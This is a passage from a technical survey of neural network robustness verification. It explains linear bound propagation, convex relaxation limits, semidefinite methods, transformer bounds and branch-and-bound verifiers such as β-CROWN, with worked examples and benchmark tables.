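1. Write the margin as a weighted sum of the last hidden layer's outputs.
2. Replace each h with a line in z. To bound the margin from below, use the lower line where the weight is positive and the upper line where it is negative.
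3. Write each z as a weighted sum of the layer before, and collect the terms.
4. Repeat until only the input is left. The result has the form: margin ≥ A·x + c.
5. Take the minimum over the perturbation set, which is A·x0 + c − ε‖A‖_q.

Song, Luan and colleagues (2026) give this recursion in full in *Privacy-Preserving Robustness Verification for Neural Networks*. If the perturbation is measured in the ℓp norm, the last step uses the dual norm, ℓq, where 1/p + 1/q = 1. For an ℓ∞ ball, this is the ℓ1 norm, the sum of the absolute values of the entries of A.

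In the small network, both hidden outputs have negative weights in the margin, so the method bounds each from above with the line h ≤ z/2 + 1. The margin is then at least 2.5 − (z1/2 + 1) − (z2/2 + 1), which simplifies to 0.5 − x1. The minimum of this expression over the square is −0.5, the same bound the zonotope gives. At radius r the bound is 2.5 − 3r, which reaches zero at r = 0.833.

These lines depend on l and u, so a deep network's early layers must be bounded before its later ones. Running the same backward procedure from every hidden neuron gives tight bounds, but the number of layer-by-layer steps then grows with the square of the depth, although a graphics processor can handle all the neurons in one layer together.

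Several methods from 2018 and 2019 follow this scheme and differ only in the lower slope. Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019) classified them in *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks*. Fast-Lin, the zonotope method DeepZ and the method of Song and colleagues give the lower line the same slope as the upper line. CROWN and DeepPoly, which two groups developed independently, choose the lower slope separately for each neuron. They usually take α = 1 if u > −l and α = 0 otherwise, which minimises the area between the lines.

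### Optimising the lower slope

The choice with the smallest area is not always the one that gives the best margin. Suppose the small network's margin were 2.5 + h1 − h2. Now h1 has a positive weight and takes its lower line, so the bound is

2.5 + α·z1 − (z2/2 + 1) = 1.5 + (α − 1/2)·x1 + (α + 1/2)·x2.

Its minimum over the square is 1.5 − |α − 1/2| − |α + 1/2|. With α = 1 this is −0.5, which is worse than the 0.5 from plain intervals.

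α-CROWN treats the slopes as adjustable parameters and improves them by gradient ascent on the bound. Starting from α = 1, where the gradient is −2, steps of size 0.1 lead to α = 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4, with bounds of −0.1, 0.3 and 0.5. The last of these is the true minimum. After each step, the verifier clips α back to the range from 0 to 1. Every slope in that range gives a valid lower line, so every bound along the way is valid too. The verifier can stop whenever it likes, and a poor optimiser costs precision but never soundness. In the competition's leading tool, α,β-CROWN, the slopes behind the hidden neurons' l and u are part of the same optimisation.

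Optimising α does not improve the bound on the original margin, 2.5 − h1 − h2. Both weights are negative, so the bound uses only the upper lines, whose slope is fixed.

*Affine-Image Propagation for Tight and Scalable Neural Network Verification* (Chiu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) separates two kinds of error in such bounds. Geometric loss comes from replacing the true set of z values with a larger one, and functional loss comes from linear bounds that fit the ReLUs poorly over that larger set. The paper shows that optimised slopes leave no functional loss over a box of z values, so the error in α-CROWN is geometric. In the small network, the true set is the diamond with corners at (±2, 0) and (0, ±2), and the box is a square with twice its area. The upper lines therefore have to be valid at z1 = z2 = 2, although no input produces those values.

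### The triangle relaxation and the single-neuron barrier

Using both lower bounds h ≥ 0 and h ≥ z together with the upper line confines the point (z, h) to a triangle. The same triangle comes out of the mixed-integer encoding when its binary variable a may take any value between 0 and 1. That encoding contains the inequalities

h ≤ u·a and h ≤ z − l(1 − a).

Multiplying the left inequality by −l and the right one by u (both multipliers are positive) and then adding them eliminates a. The result is (u − l)·h ≤ u(z − l), which is the upper line. This is why the exact solver's first relaxation in the previous section also gave −0.5.

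A linear program with a triangle for every neuron is at least as tight as any choice of single lines inside those triangles, but it still can't prove the small network robust. At the input (1, 0), both z1 and z2 are 1, and the triangles allow h1 = h2 = 1.5, which makes the margin −0.5. No convex relaxation that bounds each h from its own z alone can exclude these values. The real ReLU passes through (−2, 0) and (2, 2), so any such relaxation must contain the segment between them, which includes (1, 1.5).

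Salman and colleagues proved a general version of this limit. Methods based on linear bounds and methods based on duality, a standard way of turning a minimisation problem into a maximisation problem, can't give tighter bounds than the best convex relaxation of each activation taken separately. They then measured how much these methods could still improve before reaching the limit by solving the linear programs exactly, including one for each bound on each hidden neuron, which took more than 22 CPU-years. The table gives results for three MNIST networks with two hidden layers of 100 neurons. The first column of results gives the share of images on which an attack succeeded (including those already misclassified), and the others give the share that each verifier failed to prove robust.

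| Training | ε | PGD attack | Exact solver, one-hour limit | Full linear program | Fast linear bounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.03 | 20.37% | 48.67% | 65.70% | 75.85% |
| On PGD examples | 0.1 | 15.86% | 34.37% | 61.59% | 71.34% |
| For provable bounds | 0.1 | 13.39% | 14.45% | 17.24% | 18.32% |

For the network trained on PGD examples, solving the linear programs exactly improved on the fast bounds by about 10 percentage points. This method still failed to verify at least 41% of the images that the exact solver proved robust. More computing power would not have helped, since these were already the best bounds the relaxation allows. The gaps were much smaller for the third network, which shows that the barrier depends on training as well as on the verifier.

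Troxell and colleagues use the same weakness to build hard test cases. They pair two neurons that add different constants to the same signal s, as in ReLU(s + 0.5) − ReLU(s − 0.5). This difference is never negative. But if s ranges from −1 to 1, bounding each neuron with its own triangle allows values as low as −0.125, at s = −0.5. Averaging over thousands of such pairs doesn't reduce the error, because the error has the same sign in every pair.

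One way past the barrier, described in *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (2020), still treats each neuron separately but relates its output to all of its individual inputs instead of only to their weighted sum. On the small network, x1 is at most 1, so h1 = ReLU(x1 + x2) is at most 1 + x2, and h2 is at most 1 − x2 for the same reason. Adding the two gives h1 + h2 ≤ 2, which proves the exact margin of 0.5. The number of such inequalities grows exponentially with the number of inputs to a neuron, so a practical verifier adds only those that improve the bound. In experiments, a fast propagation method based on these inequalities outperformed the strongest possible method within Salman and colleagues' framework.

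### Relaxing several neurons together

Multi-neuron relaxations constrain a group of neurons jointly. For the small network, the single joint constraint h1 + h2 ≤ 2 is enough to show that the margin is at least 0.5. This constraint holds because neither h exceeds the absolute value of its z, and z1 and z2 lie in the diamond |z1| + |z2| ≤ 2. If the only known bounds were that z1 and z2 each lie between −2 and 2, then z1 = z2 = 2 would be possible, and treating the neurons jointly would not improve the bound. A group of k unstable neurons can have up to 2^k activation patterns, so practical tools use small groups.

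*Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations* (2023) describes which functions can be computed by some network that a given relaxation bounds exactly. For piecewise linear functions of one variable, DeepPoly and the triangle relaxation can handle every convex function, which IBP cannot, and multi-neuron relaxations can handle all functions. With two variables, single-neuron relaxations fail even on the maximum of x1 and x2. For example, a network can compute this maximum as x2 + ReLU(x1 − x2), but when both inputs are between 0 and 1, the triangle relaxation gives an upper bound of 1.5, while the true maximum is 1.

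Mao, Zhang and Vechev (2024), in *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification*, showed that joint relaxations are also limited. Even the tightest convex relaxation of an entire layer, which is far tighter than any tool computes, has arbitrarily large error on some networks. In their example, the first layer's outputs (u1, u2) can be (2, 0) or (0, 2) but never (1, 1). Any convex set containing the first two points must also contain their midpoint, (1, 1). The rest of the network computes |u1 − 1| + |u2 − 1|, which is 0 at (1, 1) but at least 1 at every point the first layer can output. A verifier that relaxes one layer at a time therefore can't prove a lower bound above 0.

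Relaxing several layers at once doesn't remove the problem unless the relaxation spans the whole network. If it spans any fixed fraction of the layers below 100%, Mao and colleagues separate the two halves of the example by inserting enough layers that only copy their inputs. The result also holds for common smooth activations such as the sigmoid. Mao and colleagues checked their proofs with the proof assistant Lean.

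They also proved two positive results. Every continuous function made of linear pieces can be represented by some ReLU network that the tightest layer-wise relaxation bounds exactly, though their construction uses the exact bounds that a verifier is trying to find, so it isn't practical. If a verifier may split the problem into cases, this relaxation never needs more cases than a single-neuron one and sometimes needs exponentially fewer. Each case takes much more computation to bound, so the theorem doesn't show which approach is faster.

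### Semidefinite relaxations

Semidefinite relaxations link neurons through products of their values. Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Semidefinite relaxations for certifying robustness to adversarial examples*, start from the fact that h = ReLU(z) is equivalent to

h ≥ 0, h ≥ z and h(h − z) = 0.

The last equation makes h equal to 0 or z, and the inequalities make it the larger of the two. A matrix P then holds an entry for every product of two values, and all the constraints are linear in P. For a real input, P has rank one, meaning that each entry is the product of two numbers from a single list. The rank condition makes the problem hard, so the relaxation replaces it with the weaker requirement that P be positive semidefinite. Minimising a linear function under these constraints is a semidefinite program, which solvers can handle in polynomial time.

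Geometrically, the relaxation replaces each number with a vector and each product with a dot product. The value of a neuron is the length of its vector along a fixed unit direction e. Raghunathan and colleagues illustrate this with the same pair of neurons as in the small network, for which the bound is short enough to work out by hand:

- The constraint h·(h − z) = 0 puts h on a sphere that has z as a diameter, so h reaches at most (z·e + |z|)/2 along e.
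- Adding the two neurons gives h1 + h2 ≤ x1·e + (|z1| + |z2|)/2.
- The input vectors have length at most 1, so x1·e ≤ 1. Also |z1|² + |z2|² = 2(|x1|² + |x2|²) ≤ 4, so |z1| + |z2| is at most 2√2.

Together these give h1 + h2 ≤ 1 + √2, or about 2.414, so the margin is at least 0.086. The semidefinite relaxation therefore proves the network robust at radius 1, which the triangle relaxation can't do, and at larger radii up to about 1.036.

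The semidefinite method's advantage over the linear program grows with layer size. For one layer of m neurons with d inputs and random weights of ±1, Raghunathan and colleagues proved that the linear program's bound on the summed outputs is at least md/2, while the semidefinite bound grows only like m√d + d√m. On a four-layer MNIST network trained on PGD examples, the semidefinite method failed to verify 18% of 1,000 test images at ε = 0.1, the linear program verified none, and the PGD attack succeeded on 9%. The comparison is somewhat biased toward the semidefinite method, because the linear program used hidden-layer bounds from plain intervals when it could have used tighter ones. The semidefinite programs took about 25 minutes per image, and the linear ones took 5.

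*(DNN)²* (Zhang, Papalia and colleagues, 2026) aims to tighten the semidefinite bounds further and compute them faster. It adds the requirement that the product of any two non-negative quantities be non-negative. For the small network, h1 − z1 and h2 − z2 are never negative, yet the semidefinite solution above gives their product as −0.207, so the added constraint excludes that solution. On small random networks, this doubly non-negative relaxation matched the exact answer in all but two instances, while the standard semidefinite bounds became looser as the networks grew wider and deeper. However, a conventional solver ran out of memory on a network with 11 hidden layers of 11 neurons. The paper's faster method finds a candidate solution with little computation, but confirming that the candidate gives a valid bound still requires solving a semidefinite program of the original size. The paper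 leaves open whether the relaxation stays this accurate on large, trained networks.

*SDP-CROWN* (2025) instead brings semidefinite reasoning into backward linear bounds, for perturbations measured in the ℓ2 norm. A box fits such perturbations loosely, because the corners of the smallest box around an n-dimensional ball are √n times as far from the centre as the ball's surface. SDP-CROWN's linear bounds need to hold only where the box overlaps an axis-aligned ellipsoid. For a ReLU layer whose inputs form a ball centred at zero, this makes the constant term of the bound at least √n times tighter. However, weight matrices tilt and stretch ellipsoids, and an axis-aligned ellipsoid that encloses a tilted one can be much larger. Chiu and colleagues therefore keep the tilted ellipsoid and also let the slopes of the bounds vary freely. The table shows the certified accuracy and average time per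 image for two networks trained on adversarial examples.

| Network and ℓ2 radius | α-CROWN | SDP-CROWN | With tilted shapes | Accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.25 | 0% (2.5 s) | 33% (7.8 s) | 90.5% (4.4 s) | 98.5% |
| CIFAR-10, 32/255 | 0.5% (2.5 s) | 9% (8.0 s) | 39.5% (24.6 s) | 63.5% |

The gain over SDP-CROWN was 2 to 11.5 percentage points on networks trained to limit how much they amplify changes, where upright ellipsoids already fit well.

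### Softmax, attention and other functions

Backward propagation works for any operation that a verifier can enclose between two linear functions. For curved activations such as the sigmoid and tanh, the bounding lines are tangents or chords, depending on how the curve bends between l and u. α,β-CROWN also supports pooling layers, trigonometric functions and transformers.

Transformers are harder to bound because of self-attention, which, as *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement* (2026) describes, consists mainly of two matrix multiplications and a softmax. In an ordinary layer, a multiplication combines a fixed weight with a changing value. In attention, both factors change with the input. If q is at least l_q and k is at least l_k, then (q − l_q)(k − l_k) can't be negative, and expanding it gives a linear lower bound:

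q·k ≥ l_k·q + l_q·k − l_q·l_k.

The other combinations of limits give another lower bound and two upper bounds. If q and k both range from −1 to 1, these bounds allow the product to be anything from −1 to 1 when q = k = 0. An attention score adds up many such products. With 64 of them and the usual division by √64, the bounds on the score at that point could be off by as much as 8. The softmax then exponentiates the score, which turns a difference of 8 into a factor of about 3,000.

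Softmax converts scores s_1, …, s_K into positive weights that add up to 1, with weight j equal to exp(s_j) divided by the sum of all the exponentials. Bounding each weight separately has the same problem as using intervals for h1 and h2. Suppose three scores each range from −1 to 1. The second and third weights can each be as low as 0.063, so adding their separate bounds gives a lower bound of 0.127 on their sum. The true minimum is 0.213, because minimizing either weight requires raising the other's score.

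*Vertex-Softmax* (2026) finds such minima exactly for any weighted sum of softmax outputs, provided each score varies independently within its interval. The sum is a ratio of two linear functions of the exponentials, so it reaches its minimum when every score is at one end of its interval. Outputs with coefficients below the minimum value take their highest scores, and those with coefficients above it take their lowest. After sorting the coefficients, a verifier needs to check only K + 1 combinations instead of 2^K. In a real transformer, however, the scores all depend on the same input, and the method doesn't account for that dependence.

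### Why looseness grows with depth

Interval errors compound even through layers without ReLUs. Applying the small network's first step twice, without ReLUs, turns (x1, x2) into (2·x1, 2·x2), so inputs between −1 and 1 produce outputs between −2 and 2. IBP doubles the interval at each step and gives −4 to 4. After 10 such steps, its intervals are 32 times too wide, and after 20 they are 1,024 times too wide. Backward linear bounds avoid this by multiplying the weights together before taking any minimum, and they are exact for a network with no unstable neurons.

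When a network has unstable neurons, error in one layer's bounds creates more error in the next layer's. Suppose a second layer of the small network contained a neuron computing ReLU(h1 + h2 − 2.5). Since h1 + h2 never exceeds 2, the neuron is always inactive and outputs 0. But the linear bounds allow h1 + h2 to reach 3, so the verifier sets u = 0.5, treats the neuron as unstable and passes impossible outputs of up to 0.5 to the next layer. Looser bounds also increase the error at neurons that really are unstable. At z = 0, where the true output is 0, the upper line has height −u·l/(u − l), so doubling both l and u doubles the error there.

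According to Salman and colleagues, the likely causes of the barrier they measured include this recursion, the relaxation error at each unstable neuron, and the use of separate ranges for neurons in the same layer. A larger radius makes all three worse, because it widens the ranges and leaves more neurons unstable. On their MNIST networks with ordinary or PGD training, relaxations could prove robustness only up to radii 1.5 to 5 times smaller than the smallest at which PGD found a counterexample.

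## Splitting the problem until the bounds suffice

When a relaxation gives a lower bound of zero or less, a verifier can divide the problem into cases and bound each one. Each case covers fewer inputs or has fewer unstable neurons, so its relaxation is usually tighter. Branch and bound repeats this division until the verifier has proved every case or found a counterexample. It turns a fast but incomplete bounding method into a complete verifier for ReLU networks.

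### The algorithm

Bunel, Lu and colleagues (2019), in *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification*, set out the method in a general form and showed that Reluplex is a special case of it. For local robustness it works as follows:

1. Attack the whole perturbation set. If the attack finds a counterexample, stop with "violated".
2. Compute a lower bound on the margin over the whole set. If it is positive, stop with "proved". Otherwise the whole set becomes the first open case.
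3. Take an open case and choose a split, which divides it into two smaller cases.
4. Bound the margin in both. If this turns up a point in the perturbation set with a margin of zero or less, stop with "violated".
5. Discard each new case whose bound is positive, and add the others to the open cases.
6. Return to step 3 until no open case remains, which completes the proof, or until time runs out, which leaves the verdict "unknown".

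On the small network at radius 1, linear bounds give a margin of at least −0.5, so the verifier has to split. Suppose it splits on the sign of z1:

- If z1 ≤ 0, then h1 is 0 and only h2 needs a relaxation. The margin is at least 2.5 − (z2/2 + 1), which is never below 0.5. This case is finished.
- If z1 ≥ 0, then h1 equals z1. The margin is at least 1.5 − 1.5·x1 − 0.5·x2, which is −0.5 at (1, 1). This case stays open.

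Splitting the open case on z2 leaves no unstable neurons, and the margin is at least 0.5 in both halves. Three finished cases therefore cover the whole square. The mixed-integer solver also covered it with three cases, and its relaxation gives the same bounds on this network.

### Splitting inputs or splitting neurons

A verifier can also cut the input region. Cutting the square at x1 = 0 narrows the ranges of z1 and z2, which brings the upper lines closer to the ReLUs. The half with x1 ≤ 0 then has a bound of 1.17, and the half with x1 ≥ 0 has a bound of −0.17. Cutting the second half at x1 = 0.5 gives bounds of 0.7 and 0.1, so three boxes are enough. A verifier that started by halving the range of x2 would get −0.17 on both sides and would need at least four boxes.

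Splitting inputs has some practical advantages over splitting neurons. The pieces are still boxes, every piece contains real inputs, and the tighter ranges improve the bounds in every layer. Splitting a neuron does little to improve the bounds in earlier layers, and no input can satisfy some combinations of neuron splits. Input splits work especially well on ACAS Xu, whose networks have only five inputs. Bunel and colleagues solved 98.4% of 188 ACAS Xu properties within an hour each by splitting whichever input seemed likely to give the best bound, while Reluplex solved 79.3% in two hours. Part of that gap may be because Reluplex used a slower linear programming solver.

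Input splitting works poorly on images. Halving the range of one of a CIFAR-10 image's 3,072 coordinates hardly changes the range of a typical neuron, and halving every coordinate once would create 2^3,072 boxes. A neuron split constrains a weighted sum of many inputs at once, and it makes that neuron exactly linear in each of the two resulting cases. *Complete Verification via Multi-Neuron Relaxation Guided Branch-and-Bound* (2022) therefore uses only neuron splits. Some tools use both methods. PyRAT splits inputs on small problems and neurons on larger ReLU networks, according to Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025).

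### Why the number of cases can explode

Each additional unstable neuron can double the number of cases, but the verifier usually discards most of them early. It can't do so when the bound starts far below the value needed for a proof and each split raises it only slightly.

A network made of 20 copies of the small one shows this. Each copy has its own two inputs, and the network's margin is the average of the copies' margins. The true minimum is still 0.5, and the linear bound is still −0.5. Each copy's bound is −0.5 until the splits settle that copy, and 0.5 afterwards. The average is positive only once 11 of the 20 copies are settled, so the verifier can't discard a case before then. Settling one copy takes three cases, as above, so settling 11 takes 3^11, or 177,147. With 40 copies, the proof needs 3^21 cases, more than ten billion, although the network has only 80 neurons.

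A larger radius can make an easy instance too hard to solve. Bunel and colleagues built test sets around this effect, using one network at several radii. Barely robust inputs are also hard, because the bounds must be almost exact to settle the last cases. Non-robust inputs can be much easier, since the search can stop at the first counterexample instead of settling every case, as a proof must. Training a network for provable bounds helps, though some networks trained this way still cause timeouts.

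The size of the search varies widely. *Mining Verdict Boundaries for Neural Network Verification* (Ren, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) recorded the trees that α,β-CROWN built for five MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks. The averages ranged from 163 to 2,535 cases per problem, while some control problems described below needed more than a billion.

### β-CROWN

Early branch-and-bound verifiers solved a linear program for every case. Backward linear bounds are far faster to compute, but in their basic form they use only part of the information in a split. They replace the split neuron's ReLU with 0 or z, then minimise over the whole perturbation set, including points outside the case.

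The variant margin from the previous section, 2.5 + h1 − h2, shows the problem. In the case z1 ≥ 0, the linear bound is

1.5 + 0.5·x1 + 1.5·x2,

which falls to −0.5 at (−1, −1). But z1 is −2 at that point, so it lies outside the case. β-CROWN, which Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2021) introduced, subtracts β·z1 from the bound for some β ≥ 0. Wherever z1 ≥ 0, this can only lower the value, so the result is still a valid lower bound for the case. It becomes

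1.5 + (0.5 − β)·x1 + (1.5 − β)·x2.

With β = 0.5 this is 1.5 + x2, which is at least 0.5, and the case is finished.

In a deep network, the verifier adds such a term for each split neuron when the backward pass reaches its layer, using −β·z if the case assumes z ≥ 0 and +β·z if it assumes z ≤ 0. The bound is sound for every non-negative β and every slope α between 0 and 1, so the verifier can improve both by gradient ascent and stop at any time. If l and u stay fixed, the best α and β give exactly the same bound as a linear program with the split constraints. Optimising l and u as well can tighten the bound further.

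The multipliers also let the verifier rule out impossible cases. Suppose the network had a second-layer neuron ReLU(h1 + h2 − 2.5), and consider the case where this neuron and both first-layer neurons are active. Then 2·x1 would have to be at least 2.5, which no point in the square satisfies. Subtracting β(2·x1 − 2.5) raises the bound by at least 0.5β, so a large enough β makes the bound positive and closes the case. Without the multipliers, such a case could keep a negative bound even after the verifier had split every neuron. Branch and bound with plain linear bounds is therefore incomplete, but Wang and colleagues proved that the version with β is complete.

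All cases share the network's weights and differ only in their neuron bounds, slopes and multipliers, so a graphics processor can process a large batch of them with the same matrix multiplications. Wang and colleagues compared β-CROWN with earlier verifiers on 100 properties of a CIFAR-10 network, allowing one hour per property. BaBSR and FSB in the table are rules for choosing the next neuron to split.

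| Bounding method | Average time | Average number of cases | Timeouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear programs, BaBSR | 2,368 s | 1,021 | 36% |
| Linear bounds without split constraints | 695 s | 119,523 | 17% |
| β-CROWN, BaBSR | 226 s | 509,609 | 6% |
| β-CROWN, FSB | 118 s | 208,018 | 3% |

With the same splitting rule, β-CROWN processed about 2,250 cases a second, compared with fewer than one every two seconds for the linear programs. The times for the older methods come from their own papers, so some of the difference is due to hardware.

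A verifier can also stop early and report the lowest bound among the remaining cases. On an MNIST network trained on adversarial examples, with ε = 0.3, β-CROWN proved the network robust on 70.5% of 200 images, taking about 21 seconds per image. A semidefinite method proved 43.4% and took more than 20 hours per image, while plain linear bounds proved 1%. Attacks showed that no verifier could exceed 76.5%. Splitting avoids the single-neuron barrier that Salman and colleagues measured, because each case gets its own relaxation.

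### Choosing the split

The best split would lead to the smallest total search, but nobody can know in advance which split that is. BaBSR, a rule by Bunel and colleagues, instead estimates how much each split would immediately improve the bound. The upper line of an unstable neuron contains the constant −u·l/(u − l), which a split removes. BaBSR multiplies this constant by the neuron's weight in the bound, corrects for the neuron's own additive constant, and picks the neuron with the largest score. A single backward pass scores all neurons. On the small network, the upper line of each neuron loosens the bound by 1, so the two scores tie.

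Filtered smart branching (FSB) takes a few neurons that BaBSR ranks highly and tests each one by computing bounds for the cases that splitting it would create. Each split takes more work, but in the table above FSB reduced the number of cases by 59% and the time by almost half.

Machine learning can also choose the split. *Neural Network Branching for Neural Network Verification* (2019) uses a graph neural network that takes the structure of the network under verification as input. In Wang and colleagues' comparison, a linear-programming verifier that chose splits this way timed out on 15% of properties for a wide CIFAR-10 network, while one that used BaBSR timed out on 49%. *Learning to Split* (2025) trains its splitting rule by reinforcement learning. A learned rule doesn't have to be proved correct, because a poor split slows verification but can't make the verdict wrong.

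Ren and colleagues also save time by splitting several neurons at once and skipping the cases in between. If the bound rises steadily along a path of the tree, the verifier only needs to find the point where it turns positive, and it can jump forward and back along the path to find that point instead of checking every case. The bound sometimes falls because α,β-CROWN chooses new slopes for each case, and these can be worse than the previous ones. For four of the five networks, the bound never fell on at least 97% of paths, but for the fifth this was true of only 72%. The method reduced average verification time by 17% to 30%.

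### Cutting planes and learned conflicts

In the example with 20 copies, the splits repeat the same argument many times. A cutting plane avoids this repetition. It is a linear inequality that holds for every real behaviour of the network but excludes some behaviour that the relaxation allows. The joint constraint h1 + h2 ≤ 2 from the previous section is a cutting plane for the small network. A verifier can use it like a split constraint, by adding a multiple of h1 + h2 − 2 to the margin, and the proof then needs no split. For the 20 copies, 20 such inequalities replace at least 177,147 cases.

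GCP-CROWN adds arbitrary cutting planes to linear bound propagation. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *General Cutting Planes for Bound-Propagation-Based Neural Network Verification*, developed it after noticing that their verifier timed out on some instances that a mixed-integer solver could solve quickly, sometimes without branching. Its cuts can combine neurons from any layers and can include the binary variables that record whether a neuron is active. To find them, GCP-CROWN runs a mixed-integer solver on CPUs with branching switched off, while a GPU works through the cases. The solver often can't verify a large network itself but can still produce useful cuts quickly. GCP-CROWN was the first verifier to solve every instance of oval20, a standard CIFAR-10 benchmark, and it took under five seconds on average. On a harder successor to that benchmark, it verified twice as many instances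 as the best tool in the 2021 competition.

BICCOS, another part of α,β-CROWN, takes its cuts from the search itself. Suppose the verifier has finished the case where neuron 1 is active and neuron 2 inactive. A counterexample can't have a1 = 1 and a2 = 0, so the verifier may add a1 − a2 ≤ 0 everywhere else. If a finished case assumed that the neurons in a set P were active and those in a set N inactive, the cut is

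(sum of a over P) − (sum of a over N) ≤ (number of neurons in P) − 1.

Cuts with few neurons are the most valuable, since they exclude the most activation patterns.

NeuralSAT uses similar information in logical form. Kaulen and colleagues describe it as combining conflict-driven clause learning, the standard technique of SAT solvers, with a bounding method that checks whether a set of neuron states can contain a counterexample. When the check rules out a combination such as "neuron 1 active, neuron 2 inactive", the solver records the clause "neuron 1 is inactive or neuron 2 is active". If it later assumes that neuron 1 is active, it can set neuron 2 to active without bounding the alternative. Unlike a clause, which only rules out combinations of states, a cut can also tighten the bound when none of its neurons has been split.

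### Splitting functions other than ReLU

Splitting a ReLU at zero gives two straight pieces, but a sigmoid or a product has no straight pieces. GenBaB, which Ladner and colleagues list among α,β-CROWN's components, extends branch and bound to such functions. It can split a neuron z at any value s into the cases z ≤ s and z ≥ s, so that tighter lines can bound the function in each case.

For example, when z is between −1 and 1, the best parallel lines around the graph of z² are the horizontal lines at 0 and 1, which are 1 apart. After a split at zero, the lines on each side are only 1/4 apart. Each halving of the range divides the gap by four but never closes it. *Incremental Verification of Neural Networks* (2023) therefore notes that activation splitting can't give a complete verifier for tanh or sigmoid, although it makes the bounds more precise. Input splitting works with any activation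 function, but high-dimensional inputs are still a problem.

### Clip-and-Verify

After many splits, the bounds l and u on the hidden neurons are often out of date. β-CROWN could in principle optimise them again for every case, but a network has far more hidden neurons than outputs, so implementations usually compute l and u once, at the start, and afterwards improve only the final bound. *Clip-and-Verify* (Zhou, Chavez and colleagues, 2025) updates l and u with much less computation, using linear inequalities that the verifier has already computed.

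The bound on the margin is one source of these inequalities. On the small network, the margin is at least 0.5 − x1, which is positive when x1 < 0.5. Any counterexample must therefore satisfy x1 ≥ 0.5, so the verifier can discard the rest of the square. In the strip that remains, z1 and z2 range from −0.5 to 2 instead of from −2 to 2. The upper lines for these narrower ranges give a margin of at least 0.1, which completes the proof without a split.

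Neuron splits are the other source of constraints on the input. If a case assumes z ≥ 0 for a neuron, the upper linear bound on z must also be at least 0 at every input in that case. This gives an inequality in the input coordinates alone, even when the neuron lies deep in the network.

Zhou and colleagues use the inequalities in two ways. Relaxed clipping shrinks the input box. Given the inequality a·x + c ≤ 0, and a coordinate x_i with a_i > 0, it computes

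x_i ≤ −(c + m_i)/a_i,

where m_i is the smallest value that the other terms can add up to within the box. For negative a_i, the same expression gives a lower limit. With one inequality, this produces the smallest box that contains all the remaining points. The verifier then evaluates its stored linear bounds for the hidden neurons over the smaller box. For a network with three hidden layers and 800 to 1,600 unstable neurons, this took 0.3 seconds per case, whereas computing all the bounds again could take 10.

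A box is sometimes too crude a description of the points that remain after a split. In the case z2 ≥ 0, for example, these points form the triangle x2 ≤ x1, and the smallest box around it is the original square. Complete clipping instead tightens each neuron's range directly. For a neuron computing 2·x2 − x1, it lowers the upper bound from 3, reached at (−1, 1), to 1, reached at (1, 1).

To do this, complete clipping attaches a multiplier to the inequality, as β-CROWN does. The resulting bound is a concave, piecewise linear function of that multiplier, so the method can find its exact maximum by sorting the points where the slope changes. With several inequalities, the method adjusts one multiplier at a time. In Zhou and colleagues' tests, it took 0.0028 seconds per round, while Gurobi, limited to ten iterations, took 2.47 seconds for similar accuracy. If a network has too many unstable neurons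 to treat them all, the verifier selects those with the highest BaBSR scores.

The results below cover three competition benchmarks that verifiers usually solve by input splitting: controllers for physical systems (lsnc), ACAS Xu, and components of computer systems (nn4sys). Each entry gives the number of cases, in millions, and the total time.

| Method | lsnc | ACAS Xu | nn4sys |
|---|---|---|---|
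| No clipping | 142.3 (115 s) | 7.15 (281 s) | 4.44 (1,581 s) |
| Relaxed clipping | 92.4 (99 s) | 3.12 (151 s) | 2.69 (1,194 s) |
| Complete clipping | 5.3 (84 s) | 1.53 (169 s) | 2.14 (2,846 s) |

Complete clipping cut the number of cases on lsnc by 96% but the running time by only 27%, because each case took much longer. On nn4sys it halved the number of cases but made verification slower. The times without clipping appear to come from the 2024 competition's machines, so the case counts are safer to compare. Across these benchmarks, clipping let the verifier prove only one more property, which was on ACAS Xu.

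Clipping made more difference on three harder control problems, which concern stability over large regions rather than local robustness. Without it, the verifier solved none of them within three days. For a simulated quadrotor, relaxed clipping took 58 hours and 2.6 billion cases, while complete clipping took 22 hours and 1.1 billion cases. Only complete clipping solved a version with a larger region, which took 29 hours.

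Clipping increased the number of proved instances on image classifiers, where the verifier splits neurons. The last column shows the number of instances that could still be robust.

| Benchmark | β-CROWN | With BICCOS cuts | With clipping | With both | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| oval22 | 20 | 25 | 22 | 27 | 29 |
| CIFAR-10 residual networks | 60 | 63 | 63 | 64 | 72 |
| CIFAR-100 | 119 | 121 | 126 | 131 | 168 |
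| TinyImageNet | 135 | 138 | 140 | 144 | 157 |

Clipping and cuts help with different instances, so the combination did best on every benchmark. On a small vision transformer with about 76,000 parameters, clipping also raised the share of proved instances from 59% to 61% and halved the average time.

Clipping can't always prevent the number of subproblems from exploding. In the example with 20 copies, the margin bound leaves only the points where the average of the 20 x1 values is at least 0.5. Any single x1 can still be −1 if the others are large enough, so clipping doesn't shrink the box.

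### FocusBranch

Under an ℓ0 limit, verification is hard because the adversary can choose which pixels to change. A 28 × 28 image has about 2.4 trillion sets of five pixels. FocusBranch, by Deng, He and colleagues (2026), splits the problem over these choices.

Each case has a set of pixels, called the focus set, and a level l. The adversary may change up to ε pixels in total, with at most ε − l of them outside the focus set. An adversary who changes all ε pixels must therefore change at least l inside it.

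Suppose the adversary may change two of four pixels, the original margin is 8, and a linear bound shows that changing pixels 1 to 4 can lower it by at most 5, 4, 2 and 1. The worst pair lowers it by 9, so the lower bound on the margin is −1. FocusBranch can create one case for each pixel, with that pixel as the focus set and a level of 1. If pixel 3 changes, the worst partner is pixel 1, and the total drop is at most 7. If pixel 4 changes, the total is at most 6. Both drops are less than 8, so these cases are finished, but the cases for pixels 1 and 2 still allow a drop of 9. Splitting those two again leaves only the pair {1, 2} unresolved, which the verifier passes to a mixed-integer solver. In a real network, the linear bound also tightens as the cases become smaller.

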